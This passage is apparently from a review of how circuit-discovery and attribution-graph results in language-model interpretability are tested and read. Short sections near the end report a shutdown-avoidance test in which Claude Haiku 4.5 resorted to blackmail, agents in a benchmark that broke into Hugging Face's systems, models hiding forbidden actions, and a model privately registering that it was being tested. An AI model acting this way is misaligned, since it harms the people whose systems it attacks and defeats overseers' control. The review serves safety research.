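| Sufficiency: keep the graph and corrupt everything else | These edges are enough to produce the behaviour | It solves the task by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use |
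| Necessity: corrupt the graph and keep everything else | The behaviour depends on something in the graph | It contains a few edges that almost any task needs |
| Comparison with random graphs of the same size | Size alone doesn't explain the result | Its edges matter for reasons unrelated to the task |
| Held-out inputs | The graph doesn't depend on the particular prompts used to find it | The same shortcut works on the new prompts |
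| Recovery of a known mechanism | The method can find a correct answer | The accepted answer is incomplete, or the test network is unusually simple |

### Sufficiency and necessity

The full model is both sufficient and necessary, so passing these two tests means little unless the graph is also small. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely all three of sparse, necessary and sufficient.

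Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three requirements into strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the examples and lose on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
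- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit usually does.

They tested six circuits from earlier work. The two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three, although both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful.

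The necessity results depended on what replaced the removed activity. When Shi and colleagues used activity from paired prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. One possible reason is that corrupting every edge gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while corrupting only some edges mixes activity from the two prompts in a way that never normally occurs. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead, and they conclude that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

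Backup heads can also make a necessary circuit look unnecessary. A useful further check is to remove the circuit and repeat the search on the rest of the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a circuit that represents whether something is alive and found no strong backup.

### Random controls and held-out inputs

A random control shows what score to expect from a meaningless graph, since that score isn't always 0. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1–0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The score also depends on how researchers draw the random graph. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete input-to-output paths, which are harder to beat than scattered edges.

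Removing a group of neurons can affect a model's answers more than removing random neurons does, even if the group carries no information about the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced that preference by 24% on ten new questions.

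But giving these neurons the activity they had on other questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around 2.53. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital. Tests with random neurons and new questions couldn't reveal this, so Yavuz recommends also swapping in activity from other inputs for the same task.

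Held-out inputs are a harder test if they differ from the original prompts in more than a few words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found separate circuits for different versions of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit that fails this test may still be correct for the prompts used to find it.

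### A known answer: the greater-than task

Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 small that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower the logits of earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether an attribution graph would recover this mechanism. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and drew the graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

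The broad route was right, in that many features linked the "11" in the starting year to the position of the prediction. Goodfire then used about 100 starting years to calculate how much each of the most influential features contributed directly to every possible end year.

The features only partly matched the known neurons. The feature with the largest effect on "18" promoted years after 12 and suppressed earlier ones almost regardless of the starting year, so it promoted 62 even when the war began in 90. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five and had no clear counterpart in the earlier work.

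The method therefore found features that prefer later years but didn't cleanly recover the comparison. The test may have been unfair, because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and suggests that pooling several prompts might give a cleaner result. The test also measured direct contributions instead of using interventions, so it doesn't show whether the unexpected features affect the answer. Shi and colleagues' results show that the reference circuit is also imperfect, so a difference from it isn't necessarily an error. Compiled transformers have exactly known circuits, but they are much simpler than trained language models.

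### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Two different graphs for the same task do not necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference with a task that needs only one mechanism. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to predict the target.

The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition, with a new set of words for each circuit, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Extracting all 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

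The circuits passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, each one kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits left the model with at most 0.44% accuracy. Each circuit also beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges, though the random sets didn't have to form connected paths.

Judged by their edges, the circuits looked specialized. Those from the same band overlapped slightly but reliably more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. Running each circuit on the other bands gave a different picture:

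| Model | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

On average, a circuit did almost as well on other word-frequency bands as on its own, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization. But in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% on more common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

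They then looked for a core of edges shared across conditions. The strict core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The strict core included most of the previous-token and induction heads, as expected for copying. Between 57% and 82% of its edges reappeared in all three extractions, compared with 1–2% of the edges found in only one condition.

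Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that adding a band's own edges to the strict core helped other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. The gains on a band's own words equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuits, which suggests that several bands share many of the added edges. That would make the broad benefit less surprising. The direct transfer results in the table are clearer evidence.

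### Swapping the stream, and a task with two mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to test the full model without relying on the extracted circuits. They replaced the stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band, then checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps within a band were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps between bands.

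These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was in the last fifth of the network for all four models. By then, the stream may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that the models represent their answers similarly for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that they compute those answers in the same way.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it can detect a difference when one exists. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized pair. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only copying, and removing MLPs damaged only recall, so these six models used different parts for the two rules.

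In those six models, the same procedure found circuits that had a Jaccard index of 0.79 when they were for the same rule and 0.21 when they were for different rules. The parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference, but the two routes were unusually separate.

The main result also held for another 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement. Circuits transferred well between bands, although those for rare words weren't consistently larger.

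Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their tests. ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions, so the circuits can't show whether rare and common words use an edge at different positions. The circuits also can't show differences between features inside a head or MLP. The transfer test could miss advantages smaller than 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study covers one model family, and the agreement experiment didn't include the interchange interventions.

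### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A sufficiency test can keep more of the model than the published graph contains. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, but source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a unit with at least one selected edge.

Suppose unit A sends 2 to each of B, C and the output on the clean prompt, and 0 to each on the corrupted prompt. B and C each pass what they receive to the output, which sums its inputs. The full model's output on the clean prompt is 6, and any value above 3 gives the right answer. The extracted graph has two edges, from A to B and from B to the output.

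| Edge | In the graph? | Carries, edge-level | Carries, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| B to output | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| A to output | No | 0 | 2 |
| A to C | No | 0 | 2 |
| C to output | No | 0 | 0 |
| **Total output** | | **2** | **4** |

The graph fails the edge-level test. It passes the source-level test because that test also kept A's direct edge to the output, which isn't in the graph.

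In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. Source-level evaluation therefore made a graph without most of the necessary edges look almost perfect. In Pythia-70M, the difference between the two levels was 22 points. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already reached 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation couldn't have inflated their accuracy nearly as much.

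### Two graphs with almost nothing in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different graphs for the same task. They learned one edge mask in GPT-2 small, then a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. For IOI, this produced graphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, or 4.1% of their union. With either graph, the model still scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all edges outside it were set to zero. Pairs of graphs for several grammar tasks and for docstrings overlapped by 5–11%.

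Chen and colleagues' necessity test casts doubt on their conclusion that one model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active during normal use. Removing the first IOI graph lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second graph's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second graph worked independently in the intact model, it should have kept accuracy high. Either both graphs depend on the few edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

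They also extracted 20 IOI graphs and found 11 edges common to all of them. With just three of these edges, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

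Such a head could still find the right name by itself. The three edges bring nothing to its queries or keys, so it should attend about equally to every token. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, the logit of "John" falls more than that of "Mary" because "John" appears twice. This is only an inference from the edges, but if it's right, the graph passes the sufficiency test by counting names, which isn't how the full IOI circuit works.

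Chen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, different graphs for the same task must exist, because the number of possible sets of edges grows much faster than the number of clearly different outputs. For example, if four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right answer's lead, the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} both add 5 without sharing an edge. The proof doesn't show that the model uses each set as a separate mechanism.

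### Many right graphs or weak methods?

These results may mean that a task has many equally good graphs, and a method returns one of them. The best evidence comes from networks so small that researchers can check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 subnetworks that computed it perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

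They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each step under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. A better search can't single out one explanation, because they all already meet the criteria.

Language models also have some real redundancy, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit show. Yavuz found more in three small models, which were asked who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activity they had when the question was only who the main character is, and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". For this and similar questions, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.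 This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, since a smaller effect was then enough to change it.

The other reading is that current methods are too weak to find the right graph. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this too:

- Changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads in a layer changed its IOI circuit, although the order has no meaning.
- EAP selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.
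- With a learned edge mask that only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When the mask had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index was 0.34.

The last result suggests that some of the variety arises because the tests require too little of the graph. The edges that reappear across bands in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study also suggest this, as does the variation between repeated samples of prompts. The tiny networks may also exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, they found fewer explanations for it, at least up to four functions. A language model has to perform far more tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations. But making the networks wider greatly increased the number of explanations.

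Both readings are probably partly right. Stricter tests and repeated extraction should remove many of the differences between published graphs, but the small networks give no reason to expect that only one graph will remain. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence can't show whether the model itself contains several independent routes. Testing that would require removing different circuits from the same model, separately and together.

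Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control behaviour. Having several matters more when someone claims to have found the mechanism, or to have shown that an unwanted mechanism is absent.

### What to ask of a published graph

A reader should look for the following:

1. **An edge-level score.** The test should keep only the edges in the diagram, and the authors should state what replaced the others and whether a different replacement changes the result.
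2. **A fair comparison for removal.** Random graphs should match the extracted one in size and types of unit, and they should connect input to output. Removing another task's graph should do less damage.
3. **A swap of content.** Giving the graph activity from other inputs for the same task should change the answer in the expected way. Otherwise, it may only supply a constant signal.
4. **New kinds of input.** The held-out prompts should include different wording and word order, with a separate score for each version.
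5. **Repeated extraction.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, keeping the edges that appear in most of them.
6. **A search for alternatives.** The authors should report whether a smaller graph, or one with different edges, works equally well, and how confident the model was before the intervention.
7. **Transfer before any claim of specialization.** If two graphs supposedly show different mechanisms, each should fail on the other's inputs.
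8. **A known answer.** The same method, with the same settings, should recover a mechanism that researchers built into a network or established by other means.

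## What the graphs show about how models compute

Even a graph that passes all these tests is only a list of units and the strengths of their connections. To explain a computation, someone still has to work out what the units represent and what the steps are. Lindsey and colleagues do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs:

1. Label each important feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.
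2. Group features that have related meanings and similar roles in the graph.
3. Follow the strongest edges between groups and write the computation down as a series of steps.
4. Predict how suppressing one group should change the later groups and the answer.
5. Suppress that group in the original model and compare the result with the prediction.

They settle the labels and groups before the last step, so they can't adjust them to fit the result.

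### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state and then the state's capital, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both feed a "say Austin" group. If these are the real steps, suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" should weaken "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas".

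Both predictions were right. Haiku named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and gave words that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the middle step by swapping features. A prompt about Oakland activates California features instead of Texas ones. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swapping in a place that isn't a US state required stronger activation.

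The changes in later groups are weaker evidence than they seem. The method fixes all activity before a chosen layer, so features before that layer must change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route, so the swap does not show how much of the normal answer depends on "Texas".

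Models other than Haiku show similar steps. The neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B had much the same roles, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the circuit in Gemma 2 2B looks similar.

### Addition, and words with opposite meanings

For "36+59=", the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and then for a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the graph.

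The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because 36 ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature adds last digits.

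Another set of graphs covers requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups shared by all three languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten remained in all three graphs after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, although the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation. One crucial link in these graphs, from "antonym" to "large", seems to work by changing where heads attend. An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so the researchers had to add that link themselves.

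### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without planning and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to do this. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Tracing back from "rabbit" led to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing both candidates' features and adding one for "green" at the line break changed the likely last word. The same change at any other token had no effect.

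The "rabbit" features also affect the words leading up to "rabbit" by activating features for comparisons, which promote "like". When the researchers suppressed these "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Such features can therefore control how a line ends, but this doesn't show that Haiku always plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model sometimes writes without a plan.

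### How planning changes with model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, says a model is planning only if it meets two conditions. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that lead up to the planned one (backward planning). The paper requires these causal effects because being able to read a future word from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model is planning. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, one can predict its later outputs even though the task needs no plan.

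They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In three simple tasks, the next word depends on the one after it:

| Choice | Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| "Is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| "El" or "la" (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

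All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote it wherever "an" was correct. Larger models did better on "an", though only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these prompts right. In the second task, smaller models could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they made this mistake even when they could work out the planned word.

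The graphs contain features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that activate features for "an". Removing the planned-word features made the models worse at predicting "an" but hardly affected how well they predicted "a". On prompts the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made them much better at predicting "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help.

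Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. When they boosted the planned-word features while freezing all other features, the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. This is planning over a very short distance, though. The neuron community that Shilov and colleagues found works in the opposite direction, helping to choose a word after "an" has already appeared.

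Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the five smaller models completed them. The largest of the five rhymed exactly about 60% of the time. In its graphs, features for the end of a verse line become active partway through the second line. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads bring forward the sound to rhyme with.

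Suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding features for another sound changed the rhyme of the second line, which ended in the new sound up to about 40% of the time in the two largest models. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one and had the steered model finish each. If the model had written the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing the altered line, but it did so equally often for both.

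The Qwen3 models therefore seem to keep track of a rhyme without using it to choose the words that lead up to it. Some graphs from the largest model did contain features for one particular word, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering models with such features on 100 simple stories sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, more often in larger models. But few outputs contained the word, led up to it and also made sense.

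The difference from Haiku may come from the models or from the tests. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for backward planning in individual poems, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured it across a large set of couplets.

### Whether a feature's connections predict its effect

All these accounts depend on feature labels, but two features can fit the same label and do different things. Anthropic described such a pair in May 2026. Both features respond to the word "green" and related contexts, and promote words related to green. On the prompt "What is the color of grass?", they are active at the same token. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

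Their outgoing connections explain the difference. The researchers ranked these connections using TWERA, which weights each one by how often the two features it links are active together. The feature that mattered connects to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal color codes. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

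To see whether this works in general, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing exactly one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score was

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5.

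| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Without the connections, Opus did little better than chance, scoring 0.457. With them, its score improved to 0.381, but the test had only ten groups. In a group of four, moving the right feature up one place changes the score by 0.33, so the improvement is about what we'd see if the right feature moved up one place in two or three groups. Opus ranked each group several times with the candidates in different orders, but repeating the rankings doesn't make up for the small number of groups. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

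The team also tried the idea on a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one connected to features about acting on it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

### Describing a graph automatically

Labelling and grouping by hand is slow, and two people may do it differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both. It starts from a graph of MLP neurons and gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. These lists include influences that the usual labelling data miss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron's activity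 only in the first three layers.

Neurons belong together if both lists are similar. If a is the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and b that of their output lists, then on one prompt

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

with negative values of a or b set to 0. Two neurons with an a of 0.9 and a b of 0.1 get 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5. If their effects on the output are opposed, they get 0. The method averages this score over the prompts on which both neurons appear and then divides the neurons into clusters. The researchers still choose the number of clusters.

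One language model then describes each cluster from its numbers. A second model sees only the description and the prompts, and tries to predict the numbers. The correlation between the predicted and the real numbers is the description's score. For eight groups that people had made by hand in the Dallas circuit, the average scores were:

| What the description covers | Human expert | Language model |
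|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tokens that the group promotes or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model because it uses the best of the model's 20 attempts for each group. For the "say Austin" group, the expert's description of the inputs was clearly better (0.67, compared with 0.44).

ADAG recovered much of the known circuit when run from start to finish on questions about state capitals. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off one labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer. Most other clusters had little effect when switched off alone.

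A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. With no intervention, 28% of its answers were harmful. Arora and colleagues switched five clusters off or doubled their activity, with 50 answers for each setting:

| Automatic label | Harmful answers, cluster off | Harmful answers, activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
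| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

ADAG found small clusters of neurons with large effects. One has 13 neurons, and another has 23 and responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. But a cluster's label isn't a reliable guide to what it does. Going by its label, switching off the "medication safety deflection" cluster should have made harmful advice more common, but it eliminated harmful advice. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice. One possible reason is that ADAG traced only the first token of the answer, while the test judged whole answers.

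### Long outputs and selected examples

A graph explains one prediction, and a long answer contains hundreds. Hanna and Ameisen think tracing a single token may be enough when everything depends on one answer. But a hidden goal may never be visible in any one token. In that case, they suggest finding a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an action, such as refusing, and tracing back from it. Few researchers have tried this.

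Investigations of real incidents have so far relied on evidence other than these graphs. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the 91-page report by the evaluator METR never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR had no way to query the main model involved. Henry attributes this partly to immature tools.

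The published graphs are also success cases. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

### Whether to keep seeking a full account

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes a full account of a model's mechanisms its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had become more urgent:

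- Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems.
- AI systems, Claude among them, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did.
- Developers want to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour.

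The team has had more success with tools that turn internal activity into text, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Each description covers the information at one point and has no edges, so it doesn't show which parts of the model produced that information or which parts use it.

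Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by measurable results on safety-related tasks. One example was an Anthropic study of whether Claude recognizes when it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

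Others think that a full account has become more realistic. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. For instance, a famous neuron in an image model had seemed to mix animal faces with the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3 32B, the estimate is roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

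Nanda objects, according to Hindustan Times, that knowing a neuron's main meaning doesn't rule out its having another role in combination with other neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that much of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts researchers use to judge whether a neuron is understandable.

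If Cammarata is right, plain neurons would make good nodes in far more of the network than earlier work suggested, and fewer graphs would need a dictionary. The edges would remain a problem, because labelling every neuron doesn't reduce the number of connections between them.
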